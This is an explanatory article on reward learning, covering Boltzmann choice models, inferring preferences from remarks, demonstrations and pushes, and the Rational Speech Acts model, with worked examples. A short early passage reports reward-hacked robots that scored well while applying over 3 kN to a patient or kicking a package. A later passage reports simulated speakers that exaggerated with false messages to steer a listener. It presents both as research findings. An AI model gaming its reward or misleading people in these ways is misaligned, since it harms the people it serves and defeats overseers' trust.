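# Learning what people want from their spoken and written remarks

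## Reward functions and what human behaviour reveals about them

When a household robot is about to cross a rug and its owner says, "Avoid the rug," the robot can treat the remark as an order for that trip only, or as evidence about what the owner cares about. That evidence would still be relevant the next day, in another room with a different rug. The second approach belongs to reward learning, a branch of robotics and artificial intelligence in which a machine estimates what a person wants from what the person does or says, and plans accordingly. Researchers first built the mathematics around actions, such as showing a robot what to do, pushing its arm, or picking the better of two recordings, and later brought remarks into the same framework.

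The robot estimates a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's behaviour by how much the person would like it. A planner or a learning algorithm then searches for behaviour with a high score.

### Why designers let robots learn the reward

Many engineers write a reward function by hand, then repeatedly train the robot on it, watch what happens and edit it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes this process as laborious and error-prone even for experts. Language models can now write reward functions too, and according to the same study, theirs typically far surpass human-written ones.

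A high score does not guarantee good behaviour. Two of the study's authors watched recordings of simulated robots and rated how natural the movements looked. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained robots earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg load. Two raters are a very small panel, but a larger one would probably also object to that much force. *RDA* (2026), which presents one of the automated systems, reports a similar failure with both human-written and machine-written rewards, in which a humanoid kicked or threw a package that it should have pushed smoothly to its destination.

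Much of the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand comes from trade-offs. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot arm that has to balance efficient motion against its distance from a person and from a table. Raising the weight on efficiency to smooth the motion in one scene makes the arm pass too close to the person in another. In the paper's case study, a hand-written reward produced the right motion in two training scenes, but many other rewards fitted those scenes equally well and gave very different motions in two new ones. After feedback consisting of one improved motion and one comparison between two motions, every remaining reward gave the right motion in all four scenes. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used driving as its example of a task whose competing aims are hard to weigh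 against each other in a hand-written reward.

Even a perfect engineer would not know everything a robot's users want, such as how a particular owner feels about a rug. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, note that what people want from a robot varies between users, between tasks and even from one day to the next. A reward learned on one occasion can also guide the robot's behaviour on others. In their example, a person pushes the robot closer to one table, and the robot then moves closer to a second table as well.

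Hand-written and learned rewards can be combined. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a hand-written reward function and uses people's preferences to correct it only where it scored something too highly.

### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete course of robot behaviour, here a path from the hall to the kitchen. A feature is a measurable property of that behaviour. Bıyık, in *Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of lecture slides, gives as examples the smallest distance to an obstacle and the average speed. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. In the notation of Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, the reward of a trajectory is

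r(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for the whole trajectory and θ is the list of weights. The dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose there are two features, the length of the path in metres and how many of those metres are on the rug. An owner who minds paths crossing the rug might have the weights (−1, −2), while one who hardly minds might have (−1, −0.5).

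| Path | Length | Metres on the rug | Reward if the owner minds | Reward if the owner hardly minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 4 | 2 | −8 | −5 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

For the first owner, the short cut scores (−1 × 4) + (−2 × 2) = −8, so the detour is better by 2. For the second owner, the short cut is better by 1. The paths and features are the same in both cases, but changing a single weight, which the robot does not know, changes which path is better.

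Bajcsy and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied the relevant features, so the robot only has to learn the weights. This is a strong assumption, because if the owner is really worried about mud from the wheels and no feature measures mud, no setting of the two weights can capture that worry. The weighted sum itself is less restrictive than it looks, since a feature can be any function of the trajectory. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose linear rewards partly because people can read them and partly because their method for fitting the weights needs the simple geometry. They also point out that only the direction of θ matters, so doubling every weight, for example, doesn't change how the paths rank.

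### From a choice to a belief

The robot starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each candidate θ, and revises it by Bayesian updating. For each candidate, it works out how probable the person's behaviour would be if that candidate were the true one. It multiplies the candidate's old probability by this figure, then rescales all the results so that they add up to one. In algebra:

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(choice | θ) × P(θ)

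The last term is the prior, the belief before seeing the evidence. The middle term is the likelihood, and the term on the left is the posterior, the belief after seeing it.

To compute a likelihood, the robot needs a model of how people choose. A person who always picked the best option would be easy to model, but real people hurry and misjudge things. The usual answer is Boltzmann choice, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The simplest case is the pairwise comparison, where the owner sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks the better one:

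P(A over B | θ) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))]

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better one approaches 1.

For the owner who minds the rug, the detour scores −6 and the short cut −8. With β = 0.1, the probability that she picks the detour is exp(−0.6) / [exp(−0.6) + exp(−0.8)], or 55%. With β = 2, it is 98%. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, which is why some questions waste the owner's time. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The rewards are almost equal, so the odds of either answer are close to 50/50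 under any plausible θ, and the car learns almost nothing.

Suppose the robot considers the two possible owners equally likely, and the real one picks the detour. With β = 2, an owner who minds the rug would take the detour with probability 0.98, and an owner who hardly minds would take it with probability 0.12. The posterior probability that she minds is therefore 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or 89%. With β = 0.1, the same choice raises that probability only from 50% to 54%.

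A high β makes the robot learn faster, but it also makes the person's mistakes mislead the robot more. Suppose the owner does mind the rug but taps the wrong picture. A robot that assumes β = 2 drops its probability that she minds from 50% to 2%, while one that assumes β = 0.1 drops it to 46%. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains a best fit at any β. They advise guessing low when there is no good estimate of β.

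Measuring β is better still. In simulations on small grid maps, Ghosal and colleagues first collected feedback from a simulated person pursuing a reward function the robot already knew, and fitted β to that feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted value led to clearly better reward estimates than a default of 1. That default is common and sometimes unintentional. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that leaving β out of the formula sets it to 1. The survey also explains that measuring β requires a known reward function because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so a careful person with mild preferences can produce the same choices as a careless person with strong ones.

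Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form of Boltzmann choice from the modest premise that a person settles for options that fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for this habit. Many patterns of choice fit the premise, and Boltzmann choice is the one with maximum entropy, which means that it assumes nothing further. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

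*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls this model the standard account of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's comparisons of an AI system's outputs. But instead of using a single fixed β, the paper varies β to give less weight to answers that a known bias has probably distorted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broader objection that human motivation does not reduce to a utility function.

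Under Boltzmann choice, the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, but people's choices sometimes do. Bıyık's slides give the example of the "compromise effect" in a coffee shop. When the shop adds a larger cup, customers shift between the existing sizes because the cup that used to be the largest now looks moderate. This hardly matters when someone compares two trajectories on a screen, but it could matter a good deal for a speaker, who chooses from a very large number of possible remarks.

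### Behaviour that comes without a menu

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. It can use more than answers to two-way questions, which make up little of human behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Its main difficulty, they noted, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour. One way to handle this is to assign probabilities to many candidate reward functions instead of choosing one.

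A demonstration is a complete example of the desired behaviour, such as the owner steering the robot around the rug by remote control. A physical correction is a push or steering input that changes what the robot is doing. In an example from Bajcsy and colleagues, a robot carries a coffee mug too high above a table and the person presses its arm down. Older controllers treated the push as a disturbance and returned to the old height as soon as the person let go. The controller Bajcsy and colleagues designed treats the push as evidence about θ and keeps the mug low for the rest of the way.

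Each of these kinds of behaviour is easy to turn into a trajectory that the reward function can score. A comparison picks one of two trajectories, a demonstration is already a trajectory, and a push bends the planned path into a nearby one that the robot can compute. A sentence has no trajectory features, such as length in metres or time spent on the rug. Jeon and colleagues ask what the reward of the sentence "Do not go over the water" could be. The formulas above don't define one, because r takes only trajectories. There is therefore no number to put in the exponent for "Avoid the rug" or anything else the owner might have said.

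## “Avoid the rug”: a remark treated as a choice among possible remarks

Jeon and colleagues score "Avoid the rug" by the rewards of the trajectories that obey it, because a remark has no reward of its own. Once every possible remark has such a score, the speaker's choice of what to say resembles a person's choice between two recordings. She has several options, each worth something to her, and she usually picks a good one.

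### Alternatives and grounding

To treat a remark this way, the robot needs to know the alternatives, meaning the other things the person could have said. It also needs a grounding, which maps each remark to the trajectories that the remark is about. For language, Jeon and colleagues use a simple grounding. They collect every trajectory consistent with the words and treat all of them as equally likely. The score of a remark is then an ordinary average:

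r̄(λ) = the average of r(ξ) over all trajectories ξ in G(λ)

Here λ is a remark, G(λ) is the set of trajectories consistent with it, and r is a candidate reward function. The likelihood of the remark has the same exponential form as before:

P(λ | r) = exp(β r̄(λ)) / Σ exp(β r̄(λ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every remark λ′ in Λ, which contains the actual remark and all its alternatives. β is again the rationality parameter. A remark is likely when the trajectories it allows are better on average than those the other remarks allow. The robot then updates its belief the same way it does after a pairwise comparison.

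In a comparison, the robot shows the person both options, so it knows which one she rejected. A speaker isn't given a list of remarks to choose from, so the robot has to assume what else she could have said. Jeon and colleagues call such a set of options implicit and warn that a robot that assumes the wrong set can draw worse conclusions about the reward.

### Three trajectories and three remarks

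Suppose the robot can go over the rug (A), go round it (B) or stay put (C). It assigns equal probability to three possible owners: one who doesn't want it to cross the rug, one who is in a hurry, and one who wants it to stay put.

| Owner | A: over the rug | B: round it | C: stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds the rug (r1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| In a hurry (r2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants it to stay (r3) | −1 | −1 | 2 |

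The owner can say "avoid the rug", which allows B and C, "go straight there", which allows only A, or "stay where you are", which allows only C. For the owner who minds the rug, "avoid the rug" is worth (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, "go straight there" is worth −1 and "stay where you are" is worth 0. With β = 1, the probability that she says "avoid the rug" is

exp(1) / [exp(1) + exp(−1) + exp(0)] = 2.72 / 4.09 = 0.67

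The same calculation for all three owners gives:

| Owner | Value of "avoid the rug" | Value of "go straight there" | Value of "stay where you are" | Probability of "avoid the rug" | Posterior after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds the rug | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| In a hurry | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Wants it to stay | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The remark doubles the probability that the owner minds the rug, from 0.33 to 0.66. It also greatly lowers the probability that the owner wants the robot to stay put. Staying put would obey the remark, but an owner who wanted that could have made a much better one.

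If the robot deletes "stay where you are" from its list of alternatives, the posterior becomes 0.47 for the owner who minds the rug, 0.10 for the one in a hurry and 0.43 for the one who wants it to stay. The owner's words, the rewards and the trajectories are the same as before. But the only alternative to "avoid the rug" is now "go straight there", which an owner who wants the robot to stay would hate. The model now predicts that she would say "avoid the rug" 82% of the time instead of 18%, so hearing it is no longer evidence against the owner wanting the robot to stay.

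The deletion also changes what the robot does. Before the remark, going round and staying put have the same expected reward, 0.67. With all three remarks on the list, hearing "avoid the rug" raises the expected reward of going round to 1.31 and lowers that of staying put to 0.35, so the robot goes round. Without "stay where you are" on the list, hearing the same remark lowers the expected reward of going round to 0.60 and raises that of staying put to 0.87, so the robot stays put.

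The effect is starker for a speaker who never errs. As β grows without limit, a remark becomes a constraint, and the robot keeps only the reward functions under which no alternative remark would have been better. With three possible remarks, the robot keeps only the reward function of the owner who minds the rug. With two, it also keeps that of the owner who wants it to stay, so it can't tell the two owners apart from the remark.

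The plain average in r̄(λ) is the least convincing part of the model, because it assumes the speaker expects the robot to pick at random among the trajectories that obey her. Suppose another trajectory, D, avoids the rug by knocking over a lamp and scores −10 for every owner. D obeys the remark, so it enters the average, and the value of "avoid the rug" to the owner who minds the rug drops from 1 to about −2.7. The model then predicts that she would say it only 5% of the time. A real owner would surely say it anyway and trust the robot not to knock over the lamp. The robot would still infer from the remark that the owner minds the rug, with a posterior probability of 0.80, because D makes the remark less attractive to all three owners. Jeon and colleagues note that other distributions could replace the uniform one, and one that favoured sensible trajectories would probably predict speech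 better.

### Literal and pragmatic listeners

A literal listener considers only what the words mean, while a pragmatic listener also considers why the speaker chose them over other words. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water." A robot that never moves obeys this instruction literally. But a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would presumably have said so, and a pragmatic robot therefore rules out standing still.

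The rug example has the same structure. A literal robot that hears "avoid the rug" rules out the owner in a hurry, whose favourite trajectory crosses the rug. Going round and staying put both fit the remark, so the robot considers the other two owners equally likely. For these two owners, staying put is worth 1 on average and going round is worth 0.5, so the robot stays put. A pragmatic robot with all three remarks on its list of possible remarks goes round. Without "stay where you are" on the list, it stays put too.

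A designer could also stop the robot from freezing by changing the grounding. Jeon and colleagues draw "avoid the rug" on a small grid map, where the consistent trajectories are those that run from the start to the goal without touching the rug. This grounding excludes staying put, because a robot that stays put never reaches the goal. If "avoid the rug" allows only B in the example above, the posterior is 0.74 for the owner who minds the rug, 0.22 for the one in a hurry and 0.04 for the one who wants the robot to stay. This works when everybody takes the goal for granted. It would be a mistake when the owner might want the robot to wait, because the designer has then decided part of what the robot was supposed to infer.

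### The Rational Speech Acts model

The reasoning about unsaid remarks comes from the study of language. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners assume a speaker is cooperative and work backwards from her words to what she must have meant. The Rational Speech Acts model expresses this mathematically with three layers: a literal listener, a speaker who anticipates how that listener would take her words, and a pragmatic listener who uses Bayes' rule to infer what that speaker meant.

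Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, introduced the model for the task of picking out an object with one word. Their speaker uses only words that are true of the object and chooses among them in proportion to their specificity, which is 1/n for a word that fits n of the objects in view. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. "Blue" fits two of them, so a literal listener gives each a probability of one half. A speaker who means the blue circle can also say "circle", which fits nothing else, so she says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square", which each fit two objects, so she says each half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives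 the blue square a probability of 60% and the blue circle 40%, if both were equally likely beforehand.

Frank and Goodman tested this on 745 people recruited online. Some bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object, and others bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. A separate group bet on the object knowing only that the speaker had used a word they didn't understand. These bets measured how much each object stood out without a useful description, and the model used them as its prior. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets about words and at 0.99 with the bets about objects. The second correlation falls to 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, which is still high for a model with no parameters fitted to the data. However, the task was very simple, and participants betting on words had only two to choose from.

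Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, gave the general form that Jeon and colleagues cite. The speaker follows a Boltzmann choice, and her utility is the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener would give to the truth after hearing her:

P(remark | truth) ∝ exp(α · ln P_literal(truth | remark))

Here α has the same role as β. When α = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving Frank and Goodman's rule about specific words.

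Their main example is the word "some". Strictly, "some of the apples are red" is true even if all of them are. Suppose a speaker has looked at three apples and can say "none", "some" or "all". If the number of red apples is equally likely to be anything from zero to three, a literal listener who hears "some" gives a probability of one third to all three being red. But with α = 1, a speaker who saw three red apples would say "all" three times as often as "some", so a pragmatic listener lowers that probability to one ninth.

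This inference should disappear when the speaker doesn't know enough to have said "all". In Goodman and Stuhlmüller's first experiment, 50 people read short stories. In one, Laura's company receives three letters, of a kind that almost always contain checks. Laura says how many letters she has opened and that some of them have checks inside. Participants bet less on three checks than on two when she had looked at all three letters, but not when she had looked at only one or two. Goodman and Stuhlmüller left out answers from participants who had misjudged how much Laura knew.

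The result also applies to a robot. "Stay where you are" counted against one of the owners above only because she could have said it. If she doesn't know the robot can wait, we can't tell from her silence about waiting whether she would like it to.

*Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, a 2016 review by Goodman and Frank, points out that the model describes what listeners assume about speakers, which is a separate question from how rational speakers actually are. People often say more than the model requires. For example, when asked to pick out a friend who wears glasses but no hat, where another face has both, helpful speakers will often say "glasses and no hat" although "glasses" should be enough. A psychologist studying listeners can leave open how rational speakers are, but a robot can't, because the accuracy of its conclusions about its owner depends on the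 accuracy of its speaker model.

### How far the two models are equivalent

Jeon and colleagues claim that their treatment of language is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model. In both, a speaker makes a noisy choice from a set of remarks, anticipating what a literal listener would do with them, and a listener reasons backward from that choice. But the quantities in the exponent differ, because Goodman and Stuhlmüller's speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs, while Jeon and colleagues' speaker wants the robot to behave well.

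The rug example shows how much this matters. To give the belief-oriented speaker something to be accurate about, count a remark as true of an owner if it allows her favourite trajectory. "Avoid the rug" is then true of the owner who minds the rug and of the one who wants the robot to stay. The owner who minds the rug has no other true remark, so she always says it. The one who wants the robot to stay says it only one time in three, because "stay where you are" would identify her exactly. The posteriors, with α and β both at 1, are:

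| Speaker model | Minds the rug | In a hurry | Wants it to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Maximises the reward, with every reward doubled | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximises the accuracy of the listener's beliefs | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The belief-oriented speaker never says anything false, so the robot rules out the owner in a hurry. In the reward model she remains possible, as somebody who chose a poor remark. The reward model is also sensitive to stakes. Doubling every reward makes a bad remark worse, so the robot becomes more confident that the speaker avoided one. Doubling the rewards has no effect on the belief-oriented speaker, since the same remarks are true of the same people. The robot goes round the rug in all three cases, and under either kind of speaker it stays put if "stay where you are" is missing from the list. The kind of speaker therefore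 considerably affects what the robot believes about its owner, but not what it does here.

In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) compared the two aims in simulations. In their game, each colour and shape has a point value, and an object is worth the sum of the two. The listener sees three objects and chooses one. The speaker knows all the values but can send only one message, such as "blue is worth −2", which the listener takes at face value.

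They first set up the kind of game that Frank and Goodman had used, where one object is the target and the others are worth nothing. The belief-oriented and reward-oriented speakers behaved identically, because when only one object has value, helping the listener identify it is the same as helping the listener earn points. Jeon and colleagues' equivalence would hold in such a setting, at least for the ranking of remarks.

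When every object had some value, the speakers diverged. Averaged over all 84 possible sets of three objects, the results were:

| Speaker | Messages that were true | Listener chose the best object | Listener's reward now | Listener's reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises accurate beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Maximises expected reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The reward-oriented speaker exaggerated. If circles were worth 1 and the best object in view was a circle, she might claim that circles were worth 2, which made the listener more likely to choose the circle. This more than doubled the listener's reward for that choice, but in other situations the resulting false beliefs served the listener slightly worse than the honest speaker's information. In a further simulation, Sumers and colleagues had the speaker consider a larger set of objects that the listener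 might later face, and she became more truthful.

No human speakers took part in these simulations, so they show that the two aims can lead to different remarks, but not which aim people have. Still, the difference matters if a robot will reuse what it learns. An owner who says "Never go near the rug" may only mildly prefer that the robot avoid it, but want to be sure it does so on this one trip. If the robot assumes she was trying to describe her preferences accurately, it will overestimate her aversion to rugs and act on that estimate in the next room.

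Jeon and colleagues' claim is therefore right about the general framework but too strong about the specific model they cite. Goodman and Frank define Rational Speech Acts as a class of models, and they list several other things that a speaker might care about, including saving effort and being kind. A speaker who cares about the robot's reward fits into that class. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) also describe a speaker who maximises the listener's rewards, and they openly present this as a change from a model about beliefs to one about decisions. The reward-oriented speaker has since been used beyond robotics. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models what makes an explanation useful with a cooperative speaker who chooses the explanation that leads the listener to better actions.

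The reward-oriented speakers also differ, to a lesser degree, in the listener they imagine. Jeon and colleagues' speaker imagines a robot that picks at random among the trajectories she has allowed. The speaker in the 2021 simulations imagines a listener that updates its beliefs and then usually chooses what looks best. That listener would be less likely than the robot to knock over the lamp, provided it already knew that lamps matter.

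### Where the grounding comes from

All of these calculations assume that G(λ) is known. Anyone can list which of three trajectories on a map avoid the rug, but in a real house the robot has to work out what "rug" refers to and which of countless paths touch it. Jeon and colleagues identify this as a key difficulty of learning from language. Earlier researchers worked on the problem directly by teaching machines to turn commands into reward functions.

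MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, trained a system on English commands paired with demonstrations of people carrying them out. Existing systems translated a command into a sequence of actions, which often worked only in the original situation. Their system learned reward functions instead, so they could use it in new environments, and even on a robot whose set of actions differed from the one in training.

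Their system relied on hand-designed symbolic reward functions. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) replaced these with a neural network. The network took a command and four small images of the robot's surroundings, with every pixel labeled by object type, and returned a reward. The robot operated in simulated houses, and the commands had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y".

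Fu and colleagues trained the network by inverse reinforcement learning on ten demonstrations per task, modelling the demonstrator's behaviour as Boltzmann choice with β = 1. At each training step, they computed how the robot would behave under the current reward and compared this with the demonstrations. They then raised the reward for what the demonstrators did more often than the robot, and lowered it for what the demonstrators did less often.

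In houses the network had never seen, a planner using the learned reward completed 36% of the tasks. A similar network that Fu and colleagues trained to output actions directly completed 9%. Another network trained on the true rewards, which would not be available in practice, reached 66%. The planner had a full map of the house. When the robot had to learn its way around by trial and error, its success rate in new houses was 8%, or 15% with extra hints that also required the map. The reward function transferred to new houses much better than the actions did, but finding behaviour that scored well on it remained a serious problem in 2019.

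Some failures concerned the meaning of the commands. The learned reward function often rewarded the robot for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down. Some commands were also ambiguous. A house might have two beds, for example, and the robot couldn't ask which one the person meant.

Both projects treat a command as a label for a task. They model only the demonstrator's choice of trajectory, not the person's choice of words. Fu and colleagues' robot could learn that "go to the cup" rewards being near a cup, but it could not learn anything from the person saying "cup" rather than "laptop", or from her silence about the rug in between. Jeon and colleagues' formula accounts for what the person could have said instead. To work outside a toy example, it needs a grounding like the ones these systems learned.

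## What a remark, a demonstration and a push each reveal in the rug example

Instead of saying "avoid the rug", the owner could drive the robot round the rug by remote control, or wait until the robot starts to cross and push it aside. Both acts favour the same trajectory as the remark does, but the robot learns something different from each. Jeon and colleagues use the same choice model for all three and change only the alternatives and the grounding.

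### Demonstrations and pushes as choices

A demonstration is already a trajectory, so it needs no grounding. Its alternatives are all the trajectories the person could have shown, a set written Ξ:

P(ξ | r) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)), summed over every ξ′ in Ξ

This set is implicit, like the set of possible remarks. In a real room it is endless, so practical methods approximate the sum, for instance by sampling trajectories.

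A push changes the robot's position at one moment by some amount Δq. The alternatives are all the other pushes the person could have given. To score a push, the robot works out how it would bend the planned path ξ_R:

P(Δq | r) = exp(β r(ξ_R + M⁻¹Δq)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ_R + M⁻¹Δq′)), summed over every possible push Δq′

The matrix M measures how sharply a deformation bends the path, and M⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly over the points before and after it. Suppose the path has five points and the owner pushes the middle one 40 cm sideways. Moving only that point would create two jumps of 40 cm between neighbours, whose squares sum to 3,200. Moving the five points by 0, 20, 40, 20 and 0 cm creates four steps of 20 cm, whose squares sum to 1,600. The robot treats the second path as the one the owner meant.

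This calculation fixes both ends of the path, so every possible push leads to a path that reaches the goal, and the reward for reaching it adds the same amount to every option. Since a Boltzmann choice depends only on the differences between rewards, the robot can't learn from the push whether the owner wants the goal reached.

### Counting what the robot learns

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit:

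H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the candidate reward functions, and p is the probability of each. A belief split evenly between two candidates has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has an entropy of 0. The robot in the rug example initially considers three possible owners equally likely, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The information gain from an act is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

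With β = 1, the owner who minds the rug would demonstrate B, the way round, with probability 0.84. The probability is 0.24 for the owner in a hurry and 0.05 for the one who wants the robot to stay put. After the robot sees the demonstration, its entropy falls by 0.60 bits to 0.98.

For the push, suppose the robot is heading over the rug (A) and the owner can leave it alone or push it onto B. In the model, the owner who cares about the rug pushes with probability 0.95, and the one in a hurry with probability 0.27. The one who wants the robot to stay put dislikes A and B equally, so she pushes with probability 0.5.

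| Evidence | Minds the rug | In a hurry | Wants it to stay | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| Push from A to B | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.18 bits |
| "Avoid the rug" | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.32 bits |
| Demonstration of B | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.60 bits |

The push and the remark are equally strong evidence that the owner is not in a hurry. The remark is stronger evidence that she doesn't want the robot to stay put, because an owner who wanted that could have said "stay where you are" but had no push that would stop the robot. The demonstration nearly rules out that she wants the robot to stay put, since she could have shown it standing still. It is weaker evidence than the remark that she is not in a hurry. An owner in a hurry would find the way round almost as good as the short cut, but "avoid the rug" would serve her less well because it also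 permits the robot to stay put.

### Why the order is not fixed

The demonstration reveals the most here because of the options in the example. If "avoid the rug" fit only B, each of the three remarks would pick out exactly one trajectory. The formula for remarks would then become the formula for demonstrations, and the remark would carry the same 0.60 bits. The same would happen to the push if the owner could also hold the robot where it is, because she could then choose among A, B and C.

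The match also depends on what else the owner could say. Suppose the owner can use the original three remarks and also "go round the rug", which fits only B. Hearing "go round the rug" gains the robot 0.56 bits. The vaguer "avoid the rug" is still an option and takes up some of the probability.

The comparison also depends on skill. Steering a robot by remote control is harder than speaking, so a designer might assume β = 0.5 for the demonstration and keep β = 1 for the remark. The demonstration of B then provides only 0.21 bits, less than "avoid the rug" provides even when that remark allows the robot to stay put.

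Jeon and colleagues compare feedback types on their small grid map, with three unknown weights for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. They assume a person who never errs, and show which reward functions remain possible after each type of feedback. A comparison between a path over the rug and a path round it rules out every reward function that favours going on the rug. A demonstration also rules out those that count the goal as bad, because some alternative paths never reach it, and those that favour dirtying the rug, because some alternative paths touch its edge. A correction rules out reward functions that favour going on the rug or dirtying it, but leaves the value of the goal open.

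The map also includes an untouched carpet, which Jeon and colleagues treat as evidence of people's past choices. They say the robot learns as much from it as from the push or the remark. The remark has no advantage over a push here, unlike in the three-trajectory example, because its grounding on this map already assumes the goal.

### Choosing which feedback to ask for

A robot that can ask for feedback has to choose the type before it knows the answer. Jeon and colleagues have it choose the type with the highest expected information gain:

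expected gain = average of log₂ [P(c | r) / P(c)]

Here c is a possible response and P(c) is its probability averaged over the robot's current belief. The average covers every candidate reward function and every response, weighted by how likely they are. In the rug example, the average is 0.73 bits for a demonstration, 0.52 for one of the three remarks and 0.28 for the choice between pushing and leaving the robot alone. A designer can also subtract a penalty for the person's time, which would favor the remark over the demonstration, since saying a sentence takes less time than driving the robot across a room.

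Their experiment covered only demonstrations and comparisons. They used eight grid maps, four for learning and four for testing, with a reward function that put weights on the red, green and blue values of each cell. The simulated person never made mistakes. They averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Over ten requests, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities quickly and then stopped helping much, while comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed them further. A robot that could request either did best by starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. On the test maps, it lost less reward than one restricted to demonstrations, and it needed fewer requests than one restricted to comparisons.

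The selection rule in this experiment slightly favoured demonstrations, because it judged a demonstration by the average number of reward functions that would remain, but a comparison by the number that would remain after the less helpful answer. The early preference for demonstrations is still plausible, because a demonstration shows that the person prefers one behaviour to many alternatives, while a comparison shows a preference over only one.

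### The choice to speak as evidence

The robot can combine several acts by multiplying their likelihoods. If the owner says "avoid the rug" and also pushes the robot from A to B, the posterior probabilities are 0.83, 0.06 and 0.11, in the table's order. The total gain is 0.76 bits, more than the demonstration gives.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the acts are independent once the reward function is known. This is reasonable when the robot asks for one type of feedback at a time. But an owner who is free to speak or push has also chosen between speaking and pushing, and that choice depends on what she wants. Jeon and colleagues call it a meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback, then picks what to do within that type:

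P(type | r) ∝ exp(β₀ × the average reward the person can expect from using that type)

β₀ sets how reliably she picks the better type.

Suppose the owner in the rug example can either use her hands, to push the robot onto B or leave it on A, or make one of the three remarks. If she wants the robot to stay put, she can expect −1 from using her hands and about 1.6 from speaking, so with β₀ = 1 she speaks 93% of the time. If the robot feels a push, it can therefore almost rule out that she wants it to stay put. The posterior becomes 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, and the gain rises from 0.18 bits for the push alone to 0.74 bits, because the robot also learns from her choice not to speak.

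The same reasoning goes badly wrong when she speaks. A push is sure to put the robot on B, while "avoid the rug" might leave it standing still, so under the model an owner who minds the rug pushes 78% of the time. When the robot hears the remark instead, it lowers its probability that she minds the rug from 0.66 to 0.38, raises its probability that she wants it to stay put to 0.43, and stays put. But the owner may have spoken only because she was sitting on the sofa, too far away to push.

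Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include the person's effort. If getting up to push reduces her reward by 2 units, the posterior probability that she minds the rug is 0.59, and the robot goes around it. A robot that draws inferences from a person's choice to speak rather than push therefore needs a fairly good estimate of how much effort pushing would have taken.

In their own simulations, which did not include language, a person could correct a robot's path or switch it off on a map with lava between the start and the goal. In one layout every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice, and a robot that took this choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout a correction was better, and the robot inferred that the goal was important because the person had not switched it off. In both cases it performed better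 on new maps than a robot that ignored the choice of feedback type, and the advantage grew with β₀.

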